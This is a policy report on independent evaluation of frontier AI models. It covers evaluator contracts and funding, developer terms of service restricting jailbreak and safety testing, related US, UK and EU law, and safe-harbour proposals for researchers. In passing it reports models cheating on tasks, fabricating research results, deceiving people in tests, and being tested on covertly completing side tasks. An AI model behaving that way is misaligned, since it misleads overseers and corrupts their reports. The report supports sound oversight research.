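These clauses haven't stopped METR from criticising its partners. In May, METR (2026) published its view that another part of Anthropic's risk reporting did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low.

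The second version of METR's review of Opus 4.6 dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its own report. METR published a list of the dropped criticisms, which helps guard against private pressure from the developer because readers can check whether Anthropic fixed each problem or only persuaded METR to drop the criticism.

The published criticism shows that Anthropic tolerated criticism in these cases, but it is weaker evidence of how a developer would behave if a report threatened a major release, because the Opus 4.6 review came out after the model went on sale and agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion.

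### Payment, free credits and liability

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. It says it relies mostly on donations and refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies. The auditing institute AVERI, by contrast, has received donations from employees of leading AI companies, The Decoder reported. Such donors may want more scrutiny of their employers, but an institute that depended on them would have to show that they did not influence its findings.

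METR accepts large amounts of free computing credit from developers, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A developer could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing the credits as well as by refusing access to its next model. METR could probably replace the credits, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it could not use donations to buy access to an unreleased model. A smaller evaluator that depends on fees from two or three developers is more vulnerable to losing either funding or access.

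METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, which show how much evaluators depend on developers' cooperation. METR produced all 12 reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with the developer. The three it produced without a company's involvement all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen.

Liability has received less attention than payment, although the accidents of July 2026 made it more urgent. Hurel and colleagues recommend liability waivers for good-faith research. A waiver can stop a developer from suing an evaluator, but it doesn't bind third parties, such as the owner of the website that a model attacked during Irregular's test. The developer and evaluator also need to settle in the contract which of them compensates third parties.

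An evaluator that has to pay for all damage its tests cause may avoid the riskiest ones, such as letting an agent with few safeguards use the internet, and so miss the most dangerous behaviour. If it never has to pay, it has less reason to secure its test systems. A reasonable compromise would be to cap the evaluator's liability, except for gross negligence, and require insurance. Penalties for breaching confidentiality need similar limits, because an evaluator unsure whether a detail is secret will probably leave it out of its report.

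### How developers describe the same tests

Developers report on outside tests in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. These reports can include the limits placed on the tests. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 disclosed that METR had only a week for testing and was given an earlier checkpoint of the model.

A developer and an evaluator may make different claims about the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol doesn't reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded only that Sol doesn't reach the higher "Critical" threshold. OpenAI may have good evidence for its stronger claim, but it can't cite METR's conclusion as confirmation. The two accounts agree that Sol cheated, as R&D World notes that OpenAI also acknowledged cases of the model cheating on tasks and making up research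 results.

The difference can also be in emphasis. Apollo Research found that o3 and the smaller o4-mini sometimes deceived people in tests. OpenAI reported this in its safety document but described the behaviour as generally harmless, according to *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

Outside reviewers can add information that a system card lacks, as METR did in its review of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and called the result an approximate upper bound on its ability. METR thought that further training could produce a higher score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems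 in Anthropic's other experiments. The contract let METR publish this exchange, so readers of the system card can take these problems into account too.

### Attempts at standard terms

Several groups are trying to replace these individual agreements with common terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, sets out the developers' view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report describes what the Forum's members do or are considering, and doesn't prescribe a standard.

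The forum wants evaluators to have "independence of judgment", but it also thinks that a company's own staff can carry out some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests. It recommends providing only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and weights, though it accepts that a version of the model with limited safety training may be helpful. Developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The forum expects evaluators to document their methods and report their results fully, but it doesn't give them a right to publish.

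The evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which sets out the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for outside evaluations. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers*. The developers' forum uses "minimum" to limit how much developers hand over, whereas the evaluators' forum uses it to mean the least that evaluators should accept.

The conflict is greater when evaluators work inside a company. A developer that followed the Frontier Model Forum's rule of minimum necessary information would probably reject the employee-level access requested in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. The developer would also have trouble presenting its own staff as independent under the EU Code.

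Hurel and colleagues approach the problem from the security side. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access, since a malicious evaluator could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Sending prompts and reading evaluation results are among the least risky. They want evaluators to ask only for the access a test requires, but they also want developers to make sure that it is enough. Their proposed controls are sensible protections against theft and misuse, but several could weaken an evaluation if a contract applied them too strictly:

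| Control | What it protects against | How it could weaken a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data after the test | Leaks of transcripts | The evaluator can't recheck a disputed result or compare it with the next model |
| Logging and reviewing the evaluator's sessions | Theft and misuse | The developer learns the test questions and could train the model on them |
| A ban on recording data in ways that would help someone copy the model | Rivals training on its answers | The evaluator may keep too few examples to support its conclusions |
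| Reporting dangerous abilities to the developer within hours | Delay in fixing a flaw | The developer can start to dispute a finding before the evaluator has finished checking it |
| Access that expires automatically | Stolen or forgotten accounts | The evaluator loses access before it can repeat a surprising result |

Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to share responsibility for most of these controls, including all the contractual ones. Their list includes responsible disclosure of weaknesses but no general right to publish. An evaluator that signed a contract based only on this list would have many duties to protect the developer's secrets and few guarantees in return.

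The proposal to log sessions also conflicts with *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), which argues that people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. The EU Code is closer to this view, because it forbids signatories from storing the inputs and outputs of pre-release external tests without permission.

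Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. They put current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, at roughly the lowest level. Audits at the highest level would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. Readers could use the levels to judge how much confidence a report deserves, though a developer could still choose an audit at a low level.

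### Terms that protect both sides

Evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they evaluate, and those companies have good reason to set conditions before sharing confidential information. Some of the conflict between the evaluator's independence and the developer's confidentiality is avoidable, because a contract can protect information without giving the developer control over the conclusions.

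A secure testing environment can help with access. Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting a model's weights with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer whose contents even its operator can't easily read. The same method could in principle hide the evaluator's questions from the developer. The two sides could also keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts that neither can open alone, instead of destroying them. A secure environment would be harder to set up than an ordinary API, so it makes most sense for tests of a model's internals or of very dangerous abilities.

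The best model so far for publication is METR's pilot, in which developers controlled the release of their own evidence but not METR's judgement. A contract could add a deadline for the developer's review and let the evaluator state whether the missing evidence affects its conclusions. The developer could still hide important evidence by calling it secret, so the parties could let a third party they both trust, such as a government institute, compare the full and redacted versions.

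Every report could also list the version tested, the number of days the evaluator had to test it, and the requests the developer refused. These details don't normally reveal trade secrets, and they would have resolved the main open question about METR's work on Sol.

Evaluators' funding is harder to make independent of developers' goodwill. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But if the companies also decided who received the money, evaluators would have to please the whole industry, so the fund would need a board that the companies don't control.

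A fund would not make a developer invite a critical evaluator back, either. A contract would offer some protection if it covered the developer's next several models and let the developer end it early only for a serious breach, such as a leak. The developer would then have to wait years to drop an evaluator that embarrassed it.

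## How terms of service restrict outside testing, and the law behind them

An evaluator without an invitation or contract can still open an ordinary account. But the largest developers' terms of service, including their usage policies, forbid many safety tests unless the developer agrees in advance.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A copy of the policies printed in October 2025 already contains the first ban. OpenAI also permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking, but doesn't explain how to distinguish benchmarking from safety testing.

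Suppose a researcher sends ChatGPT 500 harmful requests and counts the refusals. The researcher hasn't circumvented anything and could call the work benchmarking, but it is also a safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for. The permission for benchmarking appears in a passage about training other models, so it may not override the ban on unsolicited safety testing. But the ban appears in a list with weapons, violence and hacking, which suggests that OpenAI is mainly worried about tests that could hurt someone.

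Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more precise. It forbids users to bypass guardrails intentionally, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". This version took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Under this wording, a researcher who only counts refusals has a better defence than under OpenAI's terms, though some harmful requests may break other parts of the policy.

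### What the main clauses forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic's were the most extensive. Google's were broad and vague. They were also hard to find, because a Gemini user may have to consult separate terms for the Gemini API, for Google's APIs in general and for generative AI.

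The table compares the clauses that matter most to evaluators. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries describe terms in force in late 2026, and the other companies' entries come from 2024 and 2025.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, xAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned | Banned without prior authorisation | Banned at Google and Meta; xAI exempted its official red team and others with its permission |
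| Reverse engineering | Banned, unless the law overrides the ban | Banned, with the same exception for consumers | Banned for users of Google's Gemini API |
| Automated querying | Banned in ChatGPT, allowed through the API | Banned in the Claude app, allowed through the API | Google and xAI also offer APIs |
| Training on outputs | Banned for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Banned for any AI model without prior authorisation | Banned for competing models at Google, and for competing models and services at xAI; Meta's rule depends on the version of Llama |
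| Publishing benchmarks | Benchmarking allowed within limits | No specific ban for consumers, but a clause on reputational harm | Google Cloud required enough detail to repeat the test, and the right to test the customer's products in return |
| Exemption for research | Case-by-case approval | Case-by-case approval and special programmes | Google's policy allowed exceptions for scientific purposes |

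Each of these clauses has a legitimate purpose. A ban on bypassing safeguards, for example, lets a developer close a criminal's account before the criminal succeeds. But it also prohibits the most direct test of whether the safeguards work. University researchers may obey the ban even though criminals will ignore it, so the developer could learn of a weakness only after someone has exploited it.

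Bans on reverse engineering protect trade secrets. They can also prevent an evaluator from working out how a hidden filter works, which might explain why a model refuses one request and answers a similar one. OpenAI also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by bypassing its safeguards. Competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models, but evaluators need it to see whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

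Limits on automated querying prevent overload and bulk copying. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow automated access only through an API key or with explicit permission. An evaluator who needs thousands of answers must therefore use the API. The API works well for testing the model but less well for testing the product, because the chat app may add instructions and filters. For example, an API test can't show what ChatGPT would tell a 14-year-old who asks about extreme dieting.

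#### Training on a model's answers

Developers don't want rivals to copy a model by training on its answers. OpenAI also argues that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's ban covers training models intended as substitutes for its own. Anthropic's usage policy covers training any AI model, so an evaluator would need permission to train a small program to spot deception in Claude's answers.

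OpenAI's *Business terms* are more flexible and let customers train models that classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell them to third parties. The evaluator could then use a deception detector internally but couldn't give it to other researchers to check the results. OpenAI's ban also applies when someone later uses the outputs of an evaluation to train a competing model, so an evaluator who tests several companies' models should be careful about giving one developer the transcripts from another's model.

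Anthropic's commercial terms also prohibit customers from using its services to build a competing product, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. This could affect a company that both tests Claude and sells its own safety software.

#### Publishing an unflattering result

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid uses that the company reasonably believes expose it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". The clause would be useful against someone who uses Claude to run a fraud in Anthropic's name. Read literally, it could also cover a test whose results embarrass the company. A researcher could reply that the harm comes from publishing the results or from the flaw itself, not from how they used Claude. Anthropic has published plenty of criticism of its own models, so enforcing the clause against an honest study would look odd, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

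#### Clauses that affect research by accident

Some restrictions that aren't about testing still hinder it. Davidson and colleagues give several examples from psychology and the social sciences. OpenAI doesn't allow customers to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions. Both clauses protect people from surveillance, but they could also rule out a study of how accurately a chatbot guesses a volunteer's mood or personality.

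Terms of service make research on manipulation especially difficult. A good test for the EU Code might measure whether a model can change volunteers' minds by deceiving them, but Anthropic forbids products and services that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. A small experiment with informed volunteers may not count as a product or service, but a cautious ethics committee would want Anthropic to confirm this first.

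Anthropic's policy is more permissive about security research. It expressly allows customers to test systems they own or have permission to attack, so an evaluator can build a mock network and ask Claude to break into it without violating the policy. Anthropic's automatic safeguards may still block Claude's answers, although the company says a block doesn't in itself mean the user has broken a rule.

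### Licences for downloadable models

Researchers use a downloadable model under a licence instead of through an account with the developer. The developer can't monitor what a researcher does with the model on a private computer, and it has no account to suspend. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why so much outside testing used Meta's Llama 2.

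Some licences impose almost no conditions. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the similar Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. Researchers can remove the safeguards from such models, inspect their activations and publish the results without breaking the licence, though other legal limits still apply.

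Meta has used its own, more restrictive licences. The Llama 2 licence barred users from using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this if the new model had "Llama" in its name. Llama 2's licence also ends if the user brings certain intellectual property claims over the model or its outputs, which could deter an artist from testing whether the model copies protected work. In 2025, Meta withheld the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there.

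Ending a licence is a weaker sanction than closing an account, because the researcher still has the files. Meta would have to find out about the breach and go to court, where it might have to show that copyright protects a model's weights. Courts haven't settled whether it does. But a university's lawyers may refuse to let staff work with a model whose licence has ended.

### How developers enforce their terms

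Enforcement usually starts with automated systems, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use to detect possible violations. Anthropic may then warn users, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that the company considers the severity of a violation and whether the user has broken its rules before.

Automated systems have trouble telling a researcher from a criminal, because the two may send the same prompts. Anthropic warns even scientists who receive its free credits that it will act whenever an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". Since the thresholds apply to the whole organisation, one researcher's tests could also cause colleagues on the same account to lose access.

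Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. For the same months of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. The low success rate is a reason for researchers to be cautious about relying on an appeal, but it doesn't show how a genuine researcher would fare, because most of the banned users were probably not researchers and many may have deserved their bans.

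OpenAI also accepts appeals, but it says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons for acting against them, so a researcher might have to appeal without knowing which prompts caused the problem. Neither company's published rules set a deadline for deciding appeals or give researchers priority. If a study depends on comparing a model before and after an update, a suspension of a few weeks can ruin it even if the appeal succeeds.

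Developers don't always enforce their terms. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But researchers can't rely on this, because OpenAI's terms state that failing to enforce a provision doesn't waive the right to enforce it later. OpenAI could tolerate a research group's tests for two years, then close the group's account as soon as it published findings that embarrassed the company.

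### What two studies found in 2024

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They also drew on informal discussions with other researchers who test AI models. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly suspended one artist who was investigating whether its model reproduced existing images, without warning or explanation. It didn't refund suspended accounts, so the costs quickly reached hundreds of dollars. Opening new accounts was also difficult because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses.

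Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but these promises mostly covered traditional problems, such as access to someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

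The paper also describes less visible effects. Some researchers chose safer topics, such as mild prompts instead of dangerous ones, or shared their findings only with close colleagues. Many waited to see what happened to others before starting their own tests. This evidence is anecdotal, as the paper notes, and it leaves out anyone who gave up on the research out of fear, so the paper may well underestimate the problem.

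*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reached similar conclusions. It drew on interviews with researchers and covered six of the same seven companies, leaving out Meta. Few of the six had adequate appeals processes, and the existing promises not to sue seemed too weak to remove researchers' fear of legal trouble.

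The Mozilla report focuses more on who gets access. Developers that run their own access programmes can favour research that matches their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. The report also found that most developers didn't make it clear enough which model version and filters were in use. Researchers who can't tell whether the model has changed can't repeat an earlier test, even if their account is secure. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended faster appeals for researchers and, in the longer term, an access programme run by an independent body.

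### From tolerance to permission

Since 2024, developers have created more ways to get permission. Anthropic now accepts appeals and publishes figures on them, and it runs several programmes for outsiders:

| Anthropic programme | Who can take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| External Researcher Access Program | Researchers working on AI safety topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Free API credits for its standard models |
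| Cyber Verification Program | Verified organisations and, at the lowest level, individuals | Adjusted safeguards for security work |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Applicants who meet its criteria | Adjusted safeguards for work in the life sciences |
| Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Applicants accepted on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws | A free version of a model on which to look for certain jailbreaks |

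Anthropic's programme offers researchers free credits, but *What is the External Researcher Access Program* states that participants get no access to unreleased models and no exemption from the usage policy. A researcher could receive credits for a safety study and then lose their account because of that study.

The cyber programme does loosen limits. It has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and covers recent models including Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, independent researchers can get only Defense Access for now, while organisations that use the API can apply for all three levels. The programme is meant for people who use Claude to test other systems. The usage policy still applies in full, so a participant who wanted to jailbreak Claude itself would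 need separate permission.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* can provide that permission. It invites participants to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and lets them submit reports at any time. This is an improvement on 2024, but the programme covers only one type of flaw. It wouldn't help a researcher who suspects that Claude flatters users or gives worse medical advice to women. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* wouldn't help either, because it deals with flaws in the company's computer systems and excludes adversarial testing of the models.

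OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its rules on outside testing. In 2024, after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, the company extended its promise of legal protection to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained rather unclear. By October 2025, its usage policies banned unsolicited safety testing. Its current policies let it grant "specific partners" exceptions for uses that benefit society. An exception may require written terms and applies only to the approved partner, purpose and conditions, so it works much like a contract.

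Vetting makes sense for the most dangerous tests, but evaluators must then tell the developer about a test before running it, and the developer can refuse. The EU Code's commitment not to retaliate would be a better basis for independent work, but it probably doesn't protect researchers with ordinary accounts.

### What the law adds to the terms

A developer that closes an account doesn't need a court. To claim money or stop someone from publishing, it normally does.

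#### Breach of contract

A researcher who accepts the terms and breaks them has probably breached a contract. To win substantial damages, the developer would have to prove its loss. That is difficult if the researcher paid for the account, sent a few hundred prompts and reported a flaw. The cost of fixing the flaw is a poor measure of the loss, because the flaw existed before the researcher found it.

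The terms put more of the financial risk on the researcher than on the developer. OpenAI caps its own liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is higher, but doesn't cap the user's. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover its losses and reasonable legal fees if they break the terms or are alleged to have done so. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations, and only for claims by third parties. Under OpenAI's terms, a university that holds the account would therefore face more risk than an individual would.

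Most disputes with OpenAI go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI can still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

Two American cases outside AI illustrate the legal risk. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 an appeals court found that this probably didn't break federal hacking law. LinkedIn still won on its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by the social network X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had studied hate speech on the site. The judge concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. An academic who publishes a safety study resembles the nonprofit more than the data company, but even a successful defence takes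 time and money.

#### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. If breaking a website's terms were enough to exceed authorised access, an evaluator could commit a federal crime by sending a prompt that the terms forbid.

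The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had searched a police database in exchange for money, a purpose for which he wasn't allowed to use it. The court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. They don't exceed it by misusing information they are allowed to access.

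This reasoning helps a researcher who tests refusals through a valid account. The researcher is allowed to send prompts and the model generates an answer, so nobody has entered a closed file. The developer could reply that the safeguards are a gate and the researcher went around it. That argument is stronger if the researcher extracts existing material that the developer has locked away, such as another customer's data or hidden instructions. The court in *Van Buren* also left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

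A researcher's legal position weakens after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after a letter told it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account to get around a suspension could face the same argument. Anthropic's usage policy also expressly forbids opening new accounts for this purpose.

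To bring a private lawsuit, the developer would usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The time its engineers spent investigating might count. After *Van Buren*, though, the losses should relate to technical harm, such as damage to systems or data, so bad publicity wouldn't count.

The Justice Department also adopted a policy in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged". To qualify, the research must aim to find or fix a security flaw, avoid harm to the public and mainly serve security or safety. A study that tests a model's bioweapons safeguards has a good chance of qualifying. It's less clear whether a study of racial bias would, because such bias isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. The policy binds only federal prosecutors and doesn't stop a company from suing.

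Longpre and colleagues point out that companies have used hacking laws against security researchers, and that OpenAI, when the *New York Times* sued it over copyright, described the newspaper's tests of its model as hacking. That was an argument in a commercial dispute, but it suggests that a developer might describe other unwelcome tests the same way.

#### The US ban on bypassing copyright protections

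Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Copyright holders can sue, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime.

It's doubtful that a model's refusal is such a measure, because it mainly prevents the model from generating new text rather than blocking access to an existing copyrighted work. The developer would have a better case against someone who broke into the software or made a model reproduce copyrighted books from its training data.

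To remove the doubt, researchers petitioned in 2023 for an exemption covering tests of bias in generative AI, and others asked to extend it to other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions every three years, refused in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't solve them.

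In refusing the exemption, the office therefore did not find that AI safety tests are illegal, and a researcher could cite its reasoning to show that Section 1201 is rarely the real obstacle. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027, so a new petition can't help before then. An existing exemption for good-faith security research may cover some tests in the meantime, but it wasn't written with chatbots in mind.

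#### British and EU law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a program or data without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison for the basic offence. Whether access is authorised depends on the consent of whoever is entitled to control it. A developer could argue that it consented to ordinary conversations but not to attempts to defeat its safeguards. A researcher with a valid account has a strong counterargument, because the developer allowed the researcher to send prompts to the model. However, the Act contains no defence for research in the public interest.

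In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government planned a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and meet certain conditions. Its value to AI evaluators would depend largely on how it defined a vulnerability. If the definition covered only weaknesses that let someone into a computer system, the defence would not protect a researcher who showed that a chatbot encourages self-harm.

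EU law is more helpful on this point. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish serious cases of illegal access that breach a security measure. But its recitals state that breaking a user policy or terms of service shouldn't lead to criminal liability if this is the only reason the access was unauthorised. The protection is incomplete because national laws differ and a prosecutor might describe a model's safeguards as a security measure.

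European law can also override some contract terms. Someone with the right to use a copy of a computer program may study how it works, and a contract can't take this right away. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* therefore ban reverse engineering only as far as the law allows. The right is of little use to ChatGPT customers, who never receive a copy of the model. It could help people who download a model, if a court treats the weights as part of a computer program.

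Another possible route is the Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that these requests could cover AI products built into such platforms. Two European groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used the Act to ask Microsoft for data about its Copilot assistant. But the right concerns data a platform already holds, such as records of how people use a chatbot, and wouldn't oblige the platform to let researchers attack the model or to switch off its filters.

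### An example: a researcher tests refusals and publishes

Suppose an academic at an American university pays for a personal chatbot subscription. Over two weeks, the academic enters 300 prompts by hand to test whether users can get around the model's refusals to help with fraud. The academic succeeds in 40 cases, tells the company, waits 90 days and publishes the success rate but not the method.

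An academic who jailbreaks a model to test it breaks OpenAI's bans on unsolicited safety testing and on circumventing safeguards. Doing the same at Anthropic breaks its ban on jailbreaking unless the academic asked first. Sending the prompts by hand avoids the ban on automated access, and the academic isn't training another model, so that ban doesn't apply either. Telling the company before publishing and leaving out the method are good evidence of good faith, but neither is a defence under either company's usage policy.

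The companies' figures don't separate researchers from other users, so the likelihoods below are rough judgements based on the terms and past cases.

| Possible sanction | Legal basis | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked answers, a warning or slower service | Usage policy | Likely |
| Suspension or closure of the account | Terms of service | Quite possible, especially if many prompts trigger the filters |
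| Lawsuit for breach of contract | Terms of service | Unlikely, as the loss is hard to prove and the publicity would be bad |
| Private lawsuit under the CFAA | Access beyond what the developer authorised | Very unlikely |
| Private lawsuit under Section 1201 | Bypassing a copyright protection | Very unlikely |
| Federal prosecution for hacking | CFAA | Remote, given *Van Buren* and the 2022 policy |

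The company is most likely to act while the test is under way, because its automated systems are processing the prompts then. Publication creates a second risk, since the paper contains the academic's name and an admission that the tests took place. If the company has closed the account by then, the academic can't repeat the 40 successful attempts when a reviewer has a question about them. Saving complete records from the start would help the academic answer.

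Small changes to the study would alter these odds. If the academic opened a second account after a ban, a claim under the CFAA would become more plausible. If the test involved generating sexual images of children, the academic could commit a serious crime in many countries, whatever the purpose of the research. The company could give up its own right to sue, but it couldn't authorise a crime.

An academic in London would face the same contract risks but would have no public-interest defence under the Computer Misuse Act. An academic in Berlin could cite the EU directive's recital on terms of service. In all three places, the easiest precaution would be to ask the company for written permission before sending the first prompt. But if the company refused, the academic could no longer claim to have misunderstood the terms.

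## Proposals for a safe harbour for good-faith researchers

Researchers who test a model without permission depend on the developer's tolerance. A safe harbour would protect researchers who meet stated conditions, either through a promise from the developer or by law. The best-known proposal for AI appears in the same 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues that surveyed developers' terms. Its 23 authors include computer scientists, lawyers and the artist whose account Midjourney had repeatedly suspended.

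### Two promises in return for good conduct

A developer can sue a researcher or close the researcher's account, so the proposal has two parts. The first, the legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow the developer's disclosure policy. The suggested wording contains four commitments:

- The developer makes no claim under the DMCA, the US copyright law, against researchers who bypass technical protections.
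- It regards the research as "authorized" under the CFAA, the main US law against hacking.
- It waives any terms of service that forbid the research, but only for that research.
- If someone else takes the researcher to court, it makes known that the research was in good faith.

The second commitment, which gives researchers the developer's permission, may protect them more than a promise not to sue. That promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but the permission should also help a researcher who is prosecuted.

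The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and wouldn't restrict research because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer an access programme with independent review, let suspended researchers appeal, and reinstate those it penalised wrongly. "Reasonable efforts" allows for mistakes by automatic filters, so in practice the main protection is a fair way to get an account back.

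In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt services or violate anyone's privacy. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

The protection would cover research into any behaviour of the model, including answers that the usage policy forbids. The American academic who tested a chatbot's refusals to help with fraud, for example, has no protection under most existing policies because a jailbreak isn't a traditional security flaw. Under the proposal, the developer couldn't sue. If it had suspended the academic's account during the research, it would have to restore the account once a review confirmed good faith.

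### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues extend the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research from security flaws to any unwanted behaviour of an AI system. Whether someone qualifies depends on their conduct rather than who they are, so a hobbyist can qualify and a professor who sells stolen data can't. The idea comes from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media platforms.

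The legal safe harbour doesn't require researchers to get approval before they start, but they must be able to justify their actions in court if the developer sues. The proposal's most important condition is that the developer must not have sole discretion over who acted in good faith, because a company embarrassed by the research would otherwise be judging its own critic.

A court is too slow to help someone who has lost an account in the middle of a study. The proposal therefore offers developers two other ways to sort researchers from criminals:

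| | Review before the research | Appeal after a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A trusted university, public body or nonprofit | The developer, ideally with independent reviewers |
| What the researcher gets | Access through the organisation's API keys | A reasoned decision within a set time |
| Main weakness | The developer may choose only a few friendly partners | The study stops while the researcher waits |

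The paper suggests piloting the first option with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which developers already give researchers free credits. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research by acting as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

Partner organisations would be responsible for any misuse of their keys. This would reduce the developer's work, but it may make a university's lawyers as cautious as the developer's. People without an institution, such as the artist banned by Midjourney, could struggle to find a sponsor. They would need the appeal route even if advance review worked well.

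### From an open letter to a standard text

An open letter published with the paper in March 2024 asked AI companies to adopt both protections. The announcement, on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, lists OpenAI, with its extended promise, and Cohere as partial exceptions to the general lack of protection. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise.

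The letter didn't lead to general adoption of a safe harbour. Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and urged policymakers to prioritise one.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed adding protection for AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in Congress on researchers' access to social media data. A statute could bind every developer and protect researchers from prosecution, which no company can promise. But the main federal AI proposals of 2026 would give access to licensed verifiers or government evaluators, so an unlicensed researcher would probably still depend on each developer's terms.

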